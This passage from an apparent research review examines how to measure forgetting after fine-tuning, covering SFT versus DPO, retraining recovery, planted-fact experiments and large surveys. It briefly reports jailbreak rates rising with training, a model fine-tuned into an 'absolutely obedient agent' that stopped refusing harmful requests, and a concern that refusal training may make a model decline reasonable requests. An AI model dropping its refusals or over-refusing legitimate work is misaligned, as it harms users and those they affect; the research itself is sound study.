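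On that measure, SFT and DPO gave similar results. Averaged over training lengths, jailbreaks succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B 8.5% of the time after SFT on mathematics and 9.1% after DPO. In the other subjects the two differed by at most one percentage point, and all the 95% intervals overlapped. With both methods, models became more vulnerable as training went on. The clearest differences were between these two methods and those that add some restraint to the loss.

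Even this design did not keep everything else equal. DPO needs rejected answers, and the researchers included unsafe ones, which the SFT models never saw. The DPO loss they print also has no reference model, so if they trained with it as printed, they tested a different method. They don't mention repeating runs with other seeds. They describe their explanations as hypotheses and warn that the effect sizes may not hold for larger models or for training that changes all the weights.

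The model learned different amounts from the same number of training tokens, depending on the method. After 800,000 tokens of mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B scored 73.5% on GSM8K with a variant of SFT in which the model is sometimes asked for bad behaviour during training, and 60.0% with ORPO, which adds a preference term to the SFT loss. If the ORPO model had also forgotten less, that might only have been because it had learned less.

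A fixed training budget can be counted in prompts or in tokens. A preference pair contains two answers, so DPO processes about twice as much text as SFT on the same prompts, and covers fewer prompts with the same number of tokens. Using the same learning rate for both losses doesn't ensure a fair comparison, since the rate that teaches the task well with one loss may barely change the model with the other. An evaluator can measure how far each model has moved, for example by the KL divergence between its token probabilities and those of the starting model, which is zero when the two agree exactly. Yuan found that this kind of drift rose from 0.022 to 0.082 on the extraction answers during training. Such measurements need the same numerical precision for every model compared, because precision can change the results. Yuan's gap between preferred and rejected answers was about 7 with the model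 compressed to 4 bits, as in training, and about 3 with the uncompressed model.

Two models can change by the same amount during fine-tuning and still differ in how well they learned the intended behaviour. A forum report gives informal evidence of this problem, in which DPO preserved a model's capabilities but failed to teach it the target style. A method that hardly changes a model will do little harm. These invented figures show how the comparison can go wrong.

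| Training | Gain on the target task | Loss on general knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, full run | 5 points | 1 point |
| SFT, full run | 20 points | 6 points |
| SFT, stopped early | 5 points | 1 point |

At the same gain on the target task, SFT and DPO cause equal losses, although DPO's loss appears six times smaller when the full runs are compared. To compare the methods at equal gain, the evaluator needs several models from each, obtained either by saving the model during training or by repeating training with different learning rates. An approximation that takes less compute is to blend the weights of the starting and fine-tuned models, as İrsoy and colleagues did, and reduce the SFT model's change until its gain matches DPO's.

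### Comparisons that isolate the route

The most direct test trains one copy of a model by SFT on the preferred answers and another by DPO on the pairs that contain them. Saeidi and colleagues' experiment instead took the SFT answers from a separate dataset. The choice of answers matters because SFT on another model's answers can lower maths scores by itself. Even in the direct test, the training data differ in one way, because DPO also needs the rejected answers. Comparisons between other pairs of training routes address narrower questions.

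| Routes from one starting model | What the difference shows |
|---|---|
| SFT on the preferred answers; DPO on the same pairs | The combined effect of the rejected answers, the reference model and the change of loss |
| SFT on the preferred answers; the same SFT loss plus a DPO term | What the preference term adds |
| SFT then DPO; SFT then more SFT on the preferred answers | Whether the later stage matters because it is DPO or because it is extra training |
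| SFT then DPO; DPO then SFT | The effect of order |

The order of training stages can affect the result even when both stages use the same training objective. Son and colleagues found this when they used SFT to teach models two kinds of refusal. A four-arm design that tests SFT followed by DPO, but not the reverse, can't detect an order effect.

In every row, the routes should be compared at a similar gain on the target task and over several seeds. The models should also be tested with the same range of prompts and scoring methods, including plain-text prompts for a DPO model that started from a base model. Vennemeyer and colleagues come closest to the first row's comparison, although only some of their models had unsafe answers in their training data. Their similar results for SFT and DPO give reason to doubt that either loss is inherently more harmful, but jailbreak rates can't show which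 preserves more knowledge.

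## Is the missing knowledge still in the weights?

A fine-tuned model that scores badly on a benchmark may still store the knowledge it no longer shows. Comparing training routes can show which stage lowered the score, but not whether the knowledge is still there. An evaluator who has the weights can look for it by training the model a little more on material unrelated to the benchmark, then testing it again. Suppose a model's maths score has fallen by 20 points, and training on a few dozen ordinary chat answers restores it. Those answers contain no maths, so the model probably still had the skill before the extra training.

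Brief retraining can reveal abilities that no prompt brings out, for instance when a model no longer uses examples in its prompt well. But retraining changes the weights, so the evaluator has to show that the model didn't learn the ability during retraining.

### Controls for retraining

As with exemplars and reworded questions, the untouched original model and a model that never had the skill serve as controls and get the same retraining. The scores in this example are made up.

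| Model | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78% | 79% |
| Fine-tuned | 57% | 75% |
| Never had the skill | 27% | 29% |

After retraining, the gap between the original and fine-tuned models shrinks from 21 points to 4, a recovery share of 0.81. The model that never had the skill gains two points, so very little of the skill can be learned from the retraining data. If that model had risen to 45%, the fine-tuned model could have learned all 18 points of its gain during retraining.

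The untouched model matters as a comparison because even a little training can raise a score. Researchers have improved models' maths results with only ten examples, even when they garbled the solutions or attached them to the wrong problems, as long as the format was right. Such examples can improve the results of a model that has forgotten nothing, even though they can't teach it mathematics.

An experiment on safety training shows why it matters to compare against a model that never had the skill. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that presented it as an absolutely obedient agent. The share of harmful requests it failed to refuse rose from 0% to 99.8%. They then trained it on ten refusals written by the original model, and the share fell to 0.8%. They concluded that the safety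 training had survived the first round of fine-tuning. It may have, but ten refusals might also teach a model that never had safety training to refuse, and they report no such comparison. One of the ten refused questions was how to evict a tenant legally, so the model may also have learned to decline reasonable requests, but they tested it only on harmful ones.

### Training on another model's chat answers

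The forum report that described DPO as preserving a model's capabilities mainly covers SFT on answers written by another model. In its 2026 experiments, a "student" model learned to reproduce a "teacher" model's answers to Alpaca, a set of general chat instructions. The students included Qwen3 models with 4 to 235 billion parameters, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.1. The teachers ranged from the small Llama-3.1-8B to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

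The researchers trained the students with LoRA and tested them on 200 questions from each of four benchmarks. Scores mostly held up on MMLU and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions. Some students did much worse on MATH-500 and on Olympiads, a set of harder competition problems, though the loss varied widely between student-teacher pairs. With only 200 questions per test, small losses could have gone unnoticed. Removing the few maths problems from the Alpaca data made no difference.

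MMLU requires only a single-letter answer, while the maths tests require long written reasoning. Within MATH-500, the losses were also larger on harder problems. This could mean that the students had adopted a worse way of reasoning or had lost some of their ability to reason. The researchers considered four explanations.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
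| The student imitates a weaker teacher | No loss with a stronger teacher | Qwen models also lost accuracy after training on Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5 |
| Text that the student finds improbable pushes its weights in erratic directions | More improbable text does more damage | Only a weak correlation; lists of three-digit numbers were more improbable and did much less damage |
| Training adds something like random noise to the weights | Damage under every prompt | Damage under only one of two prompt labels |
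| The student adopts an unfamiliar style of reasoning | Restoring the old style restores accuracy | A little training on the student's own earlier answers usually restored it |

A weaker teacher may still have caused some of the loss. The loss tended to be larger when the teacher was worse than the student, but most of that relationship came from the Llama models, which were bad at maths and damaged most students that learned from them. The fitted line also predicted a substantial loss when teacher and student were equally good.

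In the prompt-label test, the researchers trained a student on an even mix of its own answers and the teacher's. A label in the system prompt (the instructions at the start of a conversation) marked which kind to give. The trained student did badly at maths under the teacher's label but as well as before under its own label. The same weights produced both results, so this student still had the skill. But half of its training data was its own answers, which may have protected the skill. A student trained only on the teacher's answers could have lost more.

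In the retraining experiment, students that had learned only from Llama-3.1-8B received a little further training on chat answers they had written before they were trained on the teacher's answers. In most cases, their maths scores quickly returned to the original level. The researchers call this their strongest evidence that the damage lay in the style of reasoning.

The inference from unrelated data may be flawed. Research on "subliminal learning" has found that a model can pick up traits from another model's lists of numbers when both started from the same weights. The student's earlier answers come from its own original weights, so training on them might pull it back towards those weights in general, including the parts that matter for maths. Retraining on lists of numbers written by the original student would test this. If that restored the maths score, a return of the old reasoning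 style could hardly be the reason, since the numbers contain no reasoning. The speed of the recovery makes a general return to the original weights less likely.

Prefilling, which means writing the beginning of a model's reply for it, tests for the missing knowledge without further training. The researchers took a Qwen model that had learned from Llama and began its replies with text from the original Qwen. Its accuracy rose as the opening got longer, as it did for Sun and colleagues' models with partial explanations. In both cases, the added text may have solved part of the problem. To check this, the researchers gave the same openings to Llama models, which improved much more slowly. The openings therefore probably did more than supply part of the answer, although a model that is weaker at maths may also be worse at finishing someone else's solution.

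The remaining evidence is mixed. Some Qwen3 models can reason privately before answering or skip this step. When the researchers trained two of them on teacher answers with the reasoning switched off, then tested them with it switched on, the models lost less accuracy. This fits the explanation, because training had not changed the style of the private reasoning. But student models that learned to talk like a pirate, from answers they had written when instructed to do so, lost almost no accuracy in maths. A change of voice is apparently not enough to cause the loss. If style is the cause, it must be the style of working, such as how the model divides a problem into steps and checks them.

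The researchers also let Qwen3-30B try each Olympiads problem up to 64 times, before and after training on Llama's answers, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. The gap between the two versions narrowed with more attempts but didn't close. Narrowing is weak evidence, because many attempts can hide a large difference in reliability. If the original solves a problem on half of its attempts and the trained version on a tenth, the gap is 40 points with one attempt. With 64 attempts it is about a tenth of a point, because the trained version's chance of success rises to 1 − 0.9⁶⁴, or 99.9%. The result shows that the trained model could still solve many of the problems it usually got wrong. The remaining gap may come from problems it could no longer solve, or that it would solve only after many more attempts.

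The damage may have been easy to undo because LoRA's small added matrices only turn existing abilities up or down, whereas full fine-tuning can overwrite them. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with full fine-tuning on their models below 100 billion parameters. The Qwen students again recovered completely after training on their own answers, but Llama-3.3-70B recovered less completely. It had also done worse under both prompt labels, not just the teacher's. The researchers suggest that it may have had trouble telling its own answers from those of a smaller related model, but they can't say why this would matter only under full fine-tuning, so it may really have lost some capability.

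Other experiments also suggest that the match between training text and student matters. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B to have a trait, such as concern for animal welfare, using rewrites of the same GPT-4.1 answers by either Qwen itself or GPT-4.1. Qwen kept more of its GPQA accuracy when trained on its own rewrites, and a follow-up found the same kind of damage with a stronger teacher. However, Qwen's own rewrites also taught the trait less strongly, so part of their advantage may come from changing the model less. Comparing SFT and DPO at unequal gains has the same problem.

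*How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (Huang, Yang and colleagues) avoids that problem by testing the skill the training was meant to teach. The teacher and student models took turns writing each worked solution, so that the text stayed close to the student's style. Training on these solutions raised the student's score on LCB-Pro, a programming test, by 11.25%, while training on solutions by the teacher alone lowered it by 3.25%. These results show how to avoid the damage, but only the recovery experiments address whether a damaged model still has its old skill.

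### Facts that the experimenters planted

Nobody knows exactly what a released model had learned before fine-tuning. To avoid this uncertainty, Zheng and colleagues invented 200,000 people, each with a birthday, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. They trained a small model from random weights on biographies of 100,000 of them, then trained it to answer questions about the same 100,000 people, such as "What is the birth date of Curtis Chase Emley?" This second stage (Task 0) added no facts and only taught the model to answer questions using what was already in the biographies.

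The model then trained on Task 1, which asked the same kind of question about 20,000 people it had never encountered. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. Task 1 training lasted 62,500 steps, and accuracy on the old questions never recovered to much above 20%.

The researchers then took copies of the model from every stage of training. They trained each copy once through half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Each person's attributes were random, so learning where one person was born gave no information about anyone else. Accuracy on the untrained half stayed near 100% for copies from the first 150 steps and was still 96% for the model at the end of Task 1. Without retraining, the final model got about 11% of the old questions right.

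A model that had learned only the form of the answers could not have come close to this result. There are 200 possible birth cities, 300 universities, 100 majors and 263 employers, so a guess would be right at most 1% of the time, and a guessed birthday almost never. The place of work is slightly easier to guess, because everyone at the same company works in the same city. Retraining could teach the model that HP is in Palo Alto, but not which people work at HP. The researchers also ran the procedure on copies from the initial training, before the model had finished learning the biographies, which provides a comparison with a model that lacks the facts.

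Cutting the learning rate tenfold delayed the collapse from about step 200 to about step 1,000 but did not prevent it, so the collapse was not just instability at the start of training. It did depend on the amount of new material. In a series of tasks with only 20 new people each, the model forgot little and there was little to recover.

Zheng and colleagues traced much of the change to the lower layers, the first ones to process the text. When they froze these layers during Task 1, final accuracy on the old questions rose from 11% to 44%, and the model still learned the new people almost perfectly. Mixing a fifth of the old data into the training worked better, keeping 77%. Freezing helps locate some of the damage, but it can't distinguish lost access from lost facts, because it protects the frozen weights from both. It can also hinder new learning. When Llama-3-8B had to learn a series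 of corrected facts, freezing one layer after the first batch raised the success rate from 62% to 71%, while freezing six layers throughout lowered it to 51%.

They saw something similar when they trained Llama-3-8B on eight ordinary tasks in sequence. The table shows scores for three of the tasks, averaged over three seeds.

| Most recent training | Stance of Chinese social media posts | Tone of central-bank statements | Science questions |
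|---|---|---|---|
| The task itself | 56.6% | 71.3% | 59.3% |
| Completing code (fourth task) | 44.1% | 37.1% | – |
| Science questions (fifth) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 59.3% |
| Arithmetic (sixth) | 41.8% | 62.4% | 24.5% |
| More arithmetic (seventh) | 43.3% | 66.6% | 22.4% |
| Simplifying news articles (eighth) | 45.9% | 56.4% | 23.9% |

After training on science questions, the model scored zero on classifying both posts and central bank statements. Guessing among the few labels would have scored higher, so the model had probably stopped giving labels at all. Training on arithmetic then brought the score on central bank statements back to 62%, though it can hardly have taught the model anything about monetary policy. The same arithmetic training lowered the science score by 35 points, and that score never recovered. The scores alone can't show whether the model forgot the science or the later tasks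 just didn't restore the answer format that science questions need.

### When recall returns by itself

In these experiments, a different task or some retraining brought the old scores back. Palit and colleagues explain why recall in their models partly returned without either, starting with the simple model that links each fact to an answer from one half of a vocabulary.

The model represents the question behind fact i by a vector called a key. Questions resemble one another, so the keys share a component:

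kᵢ = √α μ + √(1 − α) eᵢ

Here μ is the same for all facts, eᵢ is specific to one fact, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the keys have in common. The model multiplies the key by a weight matrix to get a hidden state h, the internal numbers from which it reads off the answer. Training on new facts changes that matrix, so it also moves the hidden states of the old facts. To a good approximation, the hidden state of old fact a moves as

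dhₐ/dt = −α δ̄

where δ̄ is the average, over the new facts, of the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on which old fact it is, so all of them move together. This is the common shift.

When all the new answers come from the second half of the vocabulary, the gradients have a shared effect of making that half more probable. This shift affects all old facts equally, so the model starts giving second-half answers for facts whose correct answers are in the first half. At the lowest point, it answered only 17% of these old facts correctly, but for 93% it still ranked the correct answer first within the first half. When the new answers come from both halves, the shifts largely cancel, and recall declines slowly without collapsing.

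The shift builds up quickly because all the new facts contribute to it. The average gradient enters every hidden state with weight α (0.5 in these simulations), while the gradient of a single new fact enters its own hidden state with weight 1/n, where n is the number of new facts (128 here). The model therefore learns what the new facts have in common long before it learns each one.

Recall returns because of normalisation, a step in nearly all language models that rescales each hidden state to a fixed length. Suppose the part that identifies a fact has length 3 and the common shift, at right angles to it, has length 4. The whole vector has length 5, so after rescaling to length 1 the identifying part has length 0.6. Without the shift it would have length 1. Early in training this shrinkage helps, because the identifying parts of the new facts still point to wrong answers. Once the model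 has learned the new facts individually, the shrinkage weakens useful information, so further training reduces the shift. This also improves recall of the old facts, although they never reappear in the training data. When Palit and colleagues removed normalisation from the simple model, recall of the old facts collapsed and never recovered.

In a small transformer (the type of network used in language models) trained on biographies, changing the learning rate or batch size moved the lowest point from step 34 to step 100. Each time, the model had learned roughly 40% of the new facts by then. With fewer new facts, the lowest point came later in the learning. Skills may show similar dips. When other researchers fine-tuned base models on long maths solutions, performance in other subjects fell at first, then recovered and eventually passed the base model's.

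### Removing one direction from the update

If a shared shift hides the old facts, removing it should bring them back. When the researchers subtracted the average change from the small transformer's scores for its possible answers, the collapse disappeared and only a slow decline remained.

They then tried a related edit on OLMo 2 1B, a released language model with a billion parameters. They used 422 old facts that could be tested without the answer appearing in the prompt. They fine-tuned the model either on invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities, nationalities and languages, or on real products and their manufacturers. No new answer began with the same token as an old one.

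A matrix of weight changes is a sum of simple parts, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction. The researchers removed the largest part from the change in each of 112 weight matrices. As a control, they removed a random part of the same size. The score on the old facts started at 87%.

| New facts and training steps | Old facts recalled | Largest part removed | Random part removed | New facts recalled | New facts, largest part removed |
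|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people, 80 steps | 28% | 77% | 28% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people, 400 steps | 38% | 70% | 38% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products, 80 steps | 73% | 88% | 73% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products, 400 steps | 55% | 79% | 55% | 100% | 66% |

At step 80 with the invented people, the edit raised recall of the old facts from 28% to 77%, while the random control changed nothing. The removed part made up only about 15% of the squared size of a typical change in the weights.

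Like İrsoy and colleagues' blends, the edited model is closer to its original weights, so the edit might have restored facts that training had overwritten. That is less likely here, because a single direction affects many facts in much the same way and is unlikely to encode hundreds of separate answers. The edit also lowered recall of the new facts, so it may simply have returned the model to an earlier point in training. For the real products, the researchers compared the edited model with the unedited model at an earlier point in training, when both recalled 34% of the new facts. The edited model recalled 88% of the old facts and the unedited one 73%. No point in the training run matched both of the edited model's scores.

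With the real products, recall of the old facts never recovered during training. Palit and colleagues suggest that the type of product hints at the manufacturer, so the common shift stays useful and training doesn't remove it. The two sets of new facts also differ in other ways, and the experiment used only one model. But after 400 steps, the edit still raised recall from 55% to 79%, so much of the apparent steady forgetting was a loss of access.

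Preventing the collapse has proved harder. Zheng and colleagues averaged the direction in which the weights moved during the first 150 steps of ten runs, then blocked movement in that direction in a new run. At best, this raised accuracy on the old facts from 11% to 13%. The directions from the ten runs had an average cosine similarity of only 0.4, so their average was a poor guide to the next run. Palit's group instead removed the main direction of the run it was repairing.

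*The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar recovery for a skill. Researchers trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on maths problems paired with worked solutions to other problems, which lowered their accuracy on GSM8K. Removing the leading directions of the weight change recovered a substantial part of the lost accuracy. Outside mathematics, the repaired model behaved much like the original. The harmful part of the change may have been concentrated in a few directions, or the edit may have removed most of the fine-tuning. A comparison at equal learning, like the one for OLMo, would help to distinguish these explanations, but training on mismatched solutions teaches no useful new skill by which to measure equal learning.

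### The erosion that follows

The slow decline after the recovery is real loss. The common shift moves all the old facts together, but each old fact also moves a little towards the answers of the new facts whose keys are most similar to its own. When the simple model got an old fact wrong, it gave the answer of the most similar new fact about twice as often as that of a random new fact. Nothing in the equations reverses these individual changes, so they accumulate for as long as the new facts produce errors.

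Removing the common shift in the weights doesn't repair eroded facts. In the simple model, doing so restored every old fact when recall was at its lowest, but only 91% after about 1,000 steps. Reminders of other facts don't help much either. Keeping 16 of the 128 old facts in the training data raised the lowest recall of the rest from 17% to 50%, but raised their recall at the end of training only from 54% to 62%. Retraining on some old facts should therefore restore access to others, but not rebuild those that have eroded. This may be why recovery in Zheng's experiment slipped from nearly 100% to 96%, although a single pass through the retraining data could also have left some facts hidden.

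### From planted facts to skills

Invented facts are independent of one another, so an evaluator can retrain a model on the facts about half of the people without teaching it anything about the rest. Skills are not independent in this way, since practice on one algebra problem helps with the next. If an evaluator retrains a model on half of a maths benchmark and it improves on the other half, it may have recovered the old skill or learned from the new examples. The retraining data for a skill therefore has to come from elsewhere, as the students' chat answers did, and the comparison with a model that never had the skill becomes more important.

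A model can also lose only part of a skill. It either gives the right birth city or doesn't, but it may still do short calculations after losing the ability to do long ones. Recovery on easy problems is then weak evidence of recovery on hard ones, so an evaluator should report recovery separately for each level of difficulty.

The biography models were also small and knew almost nothing except biographies. In a large model, many other skills depend on the same weights, which could make an old ability more robust or leave more ways to damage it. The planted facts prove that accuracy can collapse with nearly all the knowledge intact, but not how often this happens in ordinary fine-tuning. The experiments with chat answers are closer to practice, with some students of 235 billion parameters or more, and most of the students recovered too. But these experiments mainly test the loss of mathematical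 reasoning after one kind of training.

Failure to recover is weaker evidence than recovery, because retraining can fail for many reasons. There may have been too little of it, the learning rate may have been wrong, or the data may not have restored the right habit. In the chat-answer experiments, retraining with reinforcement learning instead of the students' own answers worked for some students and not for others. In OLMo, 400 steps of retraining on real products never brought the old facts back, even though most of them were still in the weights.

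Recovery after retraining is stronger evidence than failure to recover. Suppose that retraining restores the score in 60% of models that have kept a skill and in 2% of those that have lost it, and that the two cases seem equally likely beforehand. A recovery then raises the probability that the model kept the skill from 50% to 97%, while a failure lowers it only to 29%.

If retraining fails to restore a fine-tuned model's skill, an evaluator can try the same retraining on a model known to have kept the skill. One way to make such a model is to train a copy of the original to answer in a useless format until its score collapses, then confirm with another prompt that it can still do the task. If the retraining restores the copy's score but not the fine-tuned model's, it is more likely that the fine-tuned model has lost the skill.

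The speed of relearning gives further evidence. Psychologists have long used it to detect memories that people can't recall, and Palit and colleagues cite work from the 1980s that found the same effect in small neural networks. An evaluator can take the fine-tuned model and a comparable model that never had the skill, train both on the same relevant examples, and see how many each needs to reach a given score. The fine-tuned model has kept something if it needs far fewer, even if unrelated data couldn't bring the skill back, but little of use is left if it needs just as many.

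## How much real forgetting do large surveys of fine-tuned models find?

Retraining can reveal whether a model still stores something it no longer shows, but it takes time and access to the weights. Large surveys instead test many models on the same benchmarks before and after a stage of training. They cover far more models and subjects but usually use only one or two prompts per question, so the forgetting they report may include unreadable answers, refusals and changed guesses.

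### Why averages hide forgetting

Average accuracy can hide forgetting because newly correct answers offset lost ones. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on 256 examples from a medical exam. On four unrelated tests, 3.56% of answers went from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right, so average accuracy rose by 0.05 percentage points.

However, a model can start getting a question wrong without having forgotten the answer. Two of those four tests offer only two options, so a model that doesn't know the answer is right half the time by guessing, and it may guess differently after training. Kübler and colleagues also found that some answers flip even when the model hasn't changed.

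### Correcting for lucky guesses

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, count forgetting question by question and then subtract an estimate of the lucky guesses. They assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among k options. For every k − 1 wrong guesses there is then one lucky one, so a model with accuracy A has guessed correctly on a share (1 − A) / (k − 1) of the questions. Their estimate of false forgetting multiplies this by the share of questions the model gets wrong after training:

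F_chance = (1 − A_before) / (k − 1) × (1 − A_after)

The corrected figure is the share of all questions that went from right to wrong, minus F_chance, with a minimum of zero.

Here is an invented test of 100 questions with four options each.

| | Right after training | Wrong after training |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 54 | 16 |
| Wrong before | 10 | 20 |

Accuracy falls by only 6 points, from 70% to 64%, although the model now gets 16% of the questions wrong that it previously got right. The 30% it got wrong before training imply that another 10% were lucky guesses, so it knew the answers to about 60%. Subtracting F_chance, which is 10% × 36%, or 3.6%, from the 16% leaves 12.4% of the questions as forgotten, about a fifth of what the model knew. Subtracting the same 3.6% from the share of questions that went from wrong to right leaves 6.4%.

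This correction is probably too small. Suppose training changes nothing, and the model still knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and guesses again on the other 40. Three quarters of its 10 lucky guesses will now be wrong, which makes 7.5% of the questions newly wrong. The formula subtracts only 3%, so it gives 4.5% forgetting where there was none. It assumes a lucky guess is no more likely than any other answer to be wrong next time, but the model still doesn't know the answers to most of the questions it guessed on before. In the table's example, subtracting the full 7.5% would reduce the forgetting from 12.4% to 8.5%.

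### Nearly 30 models before and after training

Harmon and colleagues applied this measure to almost 30 combinations of model and training, using 12 public benchmarks. The table gives their overall results as corrected shares of all questions. "Continued pretraining" means further text prediction on a large body of specialised text. "Reasoning training" uses SFT or reinforcement learning to teach a model to write out long reasoning.

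| Training | Models | Newly wrong | Newly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining on code | Qwen2.5-Coder, 3B to 32B | 6.4–8.0% | 4.2–6.2% |
| Continued pretraining on maths | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 12.9% | 6.3% |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5, 3B to 32B; Llama 3.1 8B | 6.7–10.8% | 8.2–11.4% |
| Reasoning training of base models | QwQ-32B; three DeepSeek-R1 distilled models | 5.4–9.3% | 10.0–15.4% |
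| Reasoning training of tuned models, little data | s1.1, 7B to 32B; two LIMO models | 2.6–7.7% | 5.8–9.1% |
| The same, much data of mixed kinds | Three OpenThinker models | 2.9–12.6% | 5.3–9.7% |
| The same, much data of one kind | OpenMath2 8B; two Nemotron code models | 14.9–28.8% | 4.2–6.7% |

They conclude that common training methods cause much less forgetting than earlier research on sequential training had suggested, and that larger models usually forget less. Mixing a trained model's weights with those of the model it came from did not reliably help, unlike in İrsoy and colleagues' experiments. In one case, the mixed model repeated words and usually didn't reach an answer.

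INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, gives a rough idea of how much noise remains in these figures, because Harmon and colleagues think it is largely unchanged from the model it was trained from. After the correction, 1.3% of its answers were still newly wrong and 1.4% newly right. These rates are lower than fresh guessing would produce, probably because a model tends to repeat its guesses. Losses of 6% or more are therefore unlikely to be all noise, although smaller models guess more often and may have noisier results.

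The difference in prompts is a bigger problem. Base models received worked examples to teach them the format, while tuned models received only an instruction to reason and to finish with a line such as "Answer: B". On MMLU, the base models also answered without reasoning first. The lack of examples can make tuned models appear to have forgotten things, while the chance to reason can hide forgetting and inflate their gains. The 16 to 19 points they gained in maths after instruction tuning may be inflated in this way, because most of the maths questions come from MMLU.

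The largest losses after instruction tuning are in the categories the survey calls culture and knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B lost 25.3% in culture and 20.6% in knowledge. But the culture category contains just two tasks, on sport and film recommendations. The knowledge category combines two MMLU subjects with counting objects and answering questions about short stories, so a loss there doesn't necessarily mean a model has forgotten any facts.

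Harmon and colleagues suspect that answer format caused some of the worst results. They read individual answers from models trained for reasoning about code and found that the models would give a number when asked for a letter, or put the answer inside Python code. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math, with 21.4% of its answers newly wrong, sometimes wrote random text in several languages.

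### The same models under a chat template

Harmon and colleagues also gave the continually pretrained models the zero-shot chat prompt they used for tuned models. With this prompt, the coding models seemed to have forgotten a great deal. They often wrote code after or around their answers, even when asked who was president, which made the answers hard to extract. With few-shot prompts, the same models showed far less forgetting (the 6.4–8.0% in the table). Testing with only the chat prompt would have shown a large loss of knowledge that was mostly a change in how the models replied.

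Harmon and colleagues left truthfulness and safety tests out of every comparison involving a base model because worked examples would bias the answers. They propose trying "no-knowledge" examples in future work, which show only the format, like the blanked-out examples Cheng and colleagues used in maths. Giving these to both base and tuned models would also remove the mismatch between their prompts.

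### What a model can do, will do and how it does it

A survey can also sort losses by type instead of counting every wrong answer as forgetting. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) divides 28 benchmarks into three groups. CAN covers competence, such as knowledge, reasoning and robustness to other languages. WILL covers default behaviour, such as refusing, leaving things out and writing at length. HOW covers carrying out instructions, such as following a format, using tools and keeping to earlier requests in a conversation.

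The researchers started from seven instruction-tuned models (three Qwen3, two Llama and two Gemma) with 4 to 80 billion parameters. They trained each on legal or medical data mixed with general data, using instruction fine-tuning (a form of SFT), DPO, or one followed by the other. Results are percentage changes relative to the starting model, so a fall from 40% to 36% counts as −10%, though it is only 4 percentage points.

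On average, SFT lowered the scores by 12.7% and DPO by about 2.5%. The main runs used different data for the two methods, with learning rates chosen to give similar gains in the target field. A further comparison used equal amounts of data, the same mix of fields and the same learning rate, and DPO still lowered the scores by less than 3%. DPO could have learned less in those matched runs, but the two comparisons have different weaknesses and agree, which is good evidence that DPO changes an already tuned model less than SFT does. The measures include behaviour that a user might be happy to see change, so the results don't show that SFT destroys five times as much knowledge.

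The WILL measures need particular care, because a minus sign means something different for each. These results are for models trained on legal data.

| Measure | What a negative value means | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing unsafe requests | The model refuses fewer of them | After DPO: Qwen −1.1%, Llama −7.1% |
| Responding when the question is missing | The model refuses more often | After SFT: Llama −17.5%, Gemma −54.9% |
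| Covering the main points of a reference answer | The model leaves out more | After SFT: Qwen −0.9%, Llama −14.1%, Gemma −18.5% |
| Length of replies | The replies are shorter | After SFT: Qwen −3.4%, Llama −35.8%, Gemma −39.3% |
| Use of bullet points, tables and emojis | The model uses fewer | After SFT: Qwen −6.9%, Llama −41.3%, Gemma −46.5% |

So "less willing" in the first row means that a model has become more likely to help with something harmful, while in the second row it means that the model refuses more often. For the second measure, the researchers cut the last 100 tokens from a long prompt, which removed the question. The paper says in one place that the model should notice the problem and neither refuse nor invent an answer, but elsewhere it defines the score as how often the model attempts a response instead of refusing. Under that definition, an invented answer would count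 as a success. Gemma's fall of 54.9% could therefore include replies that most users would prefer.

HOW losses were concentrated in Llama, and DPO reversed many of them. Llama's instruction-following score was 13.5% lower after SFT but only 1.7% lower after SFT followed by DPO. Llama also did 16.6% worse at keeping track of a conversation, and Gemma did 10.2% worse. Across the experiments, scores for conversation tracking tended to vary with the length and formatting of replies, so the shorter replies may explain part of the decline.

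The CAN losses are the closest to forgetting in the usual sense:

- Scores for knowledge and skills fell by 4.3% in Llama and 11.3% in Gemma after SFT, mainly in maths and code, while Qwen stayed stable. DPO after SFT restored some of the maths, but its effect on code was less consistent.
- Reasoning scores followed the same pattern, with Llama down 8.2%.
- Multilingual scores fell the most. Llama lost up to 29.4% after SFT, and Qwen was also badly affected, while Gemma mostly kept its scores.
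- Answering from a supplied text and staying faithful to evidence declined only slightly in every family.

Thede and colleagues describe CAN as what a model can do if prompted ideally, but they tested every model with the same fixed prompts and settings. For multiple-choice questions, they had a language model check any answer that broke the format, so unreadable answers should affect the results less than in Harmon and colleagues' survey. They repeated each evaluation three times, which does not measure how much the results would vary between training runs.

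Model size had no consistent effect on forgetting in these experiments, contrary to Harmon and colleagues' results. Training on general instructions instead of legal ones didn't consistently reduce forgetting either. A company therefore can't assume that a larger model or broader data will prevent it.

### Twenty facts written one after another

Neither survey's researchers knew exactly what their models had stored. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* by training Qwen3-4B on 20 invented facts, one at a time. One fact was that "Zorvathine" is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. They then asked the model questions that required using a fact, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen.

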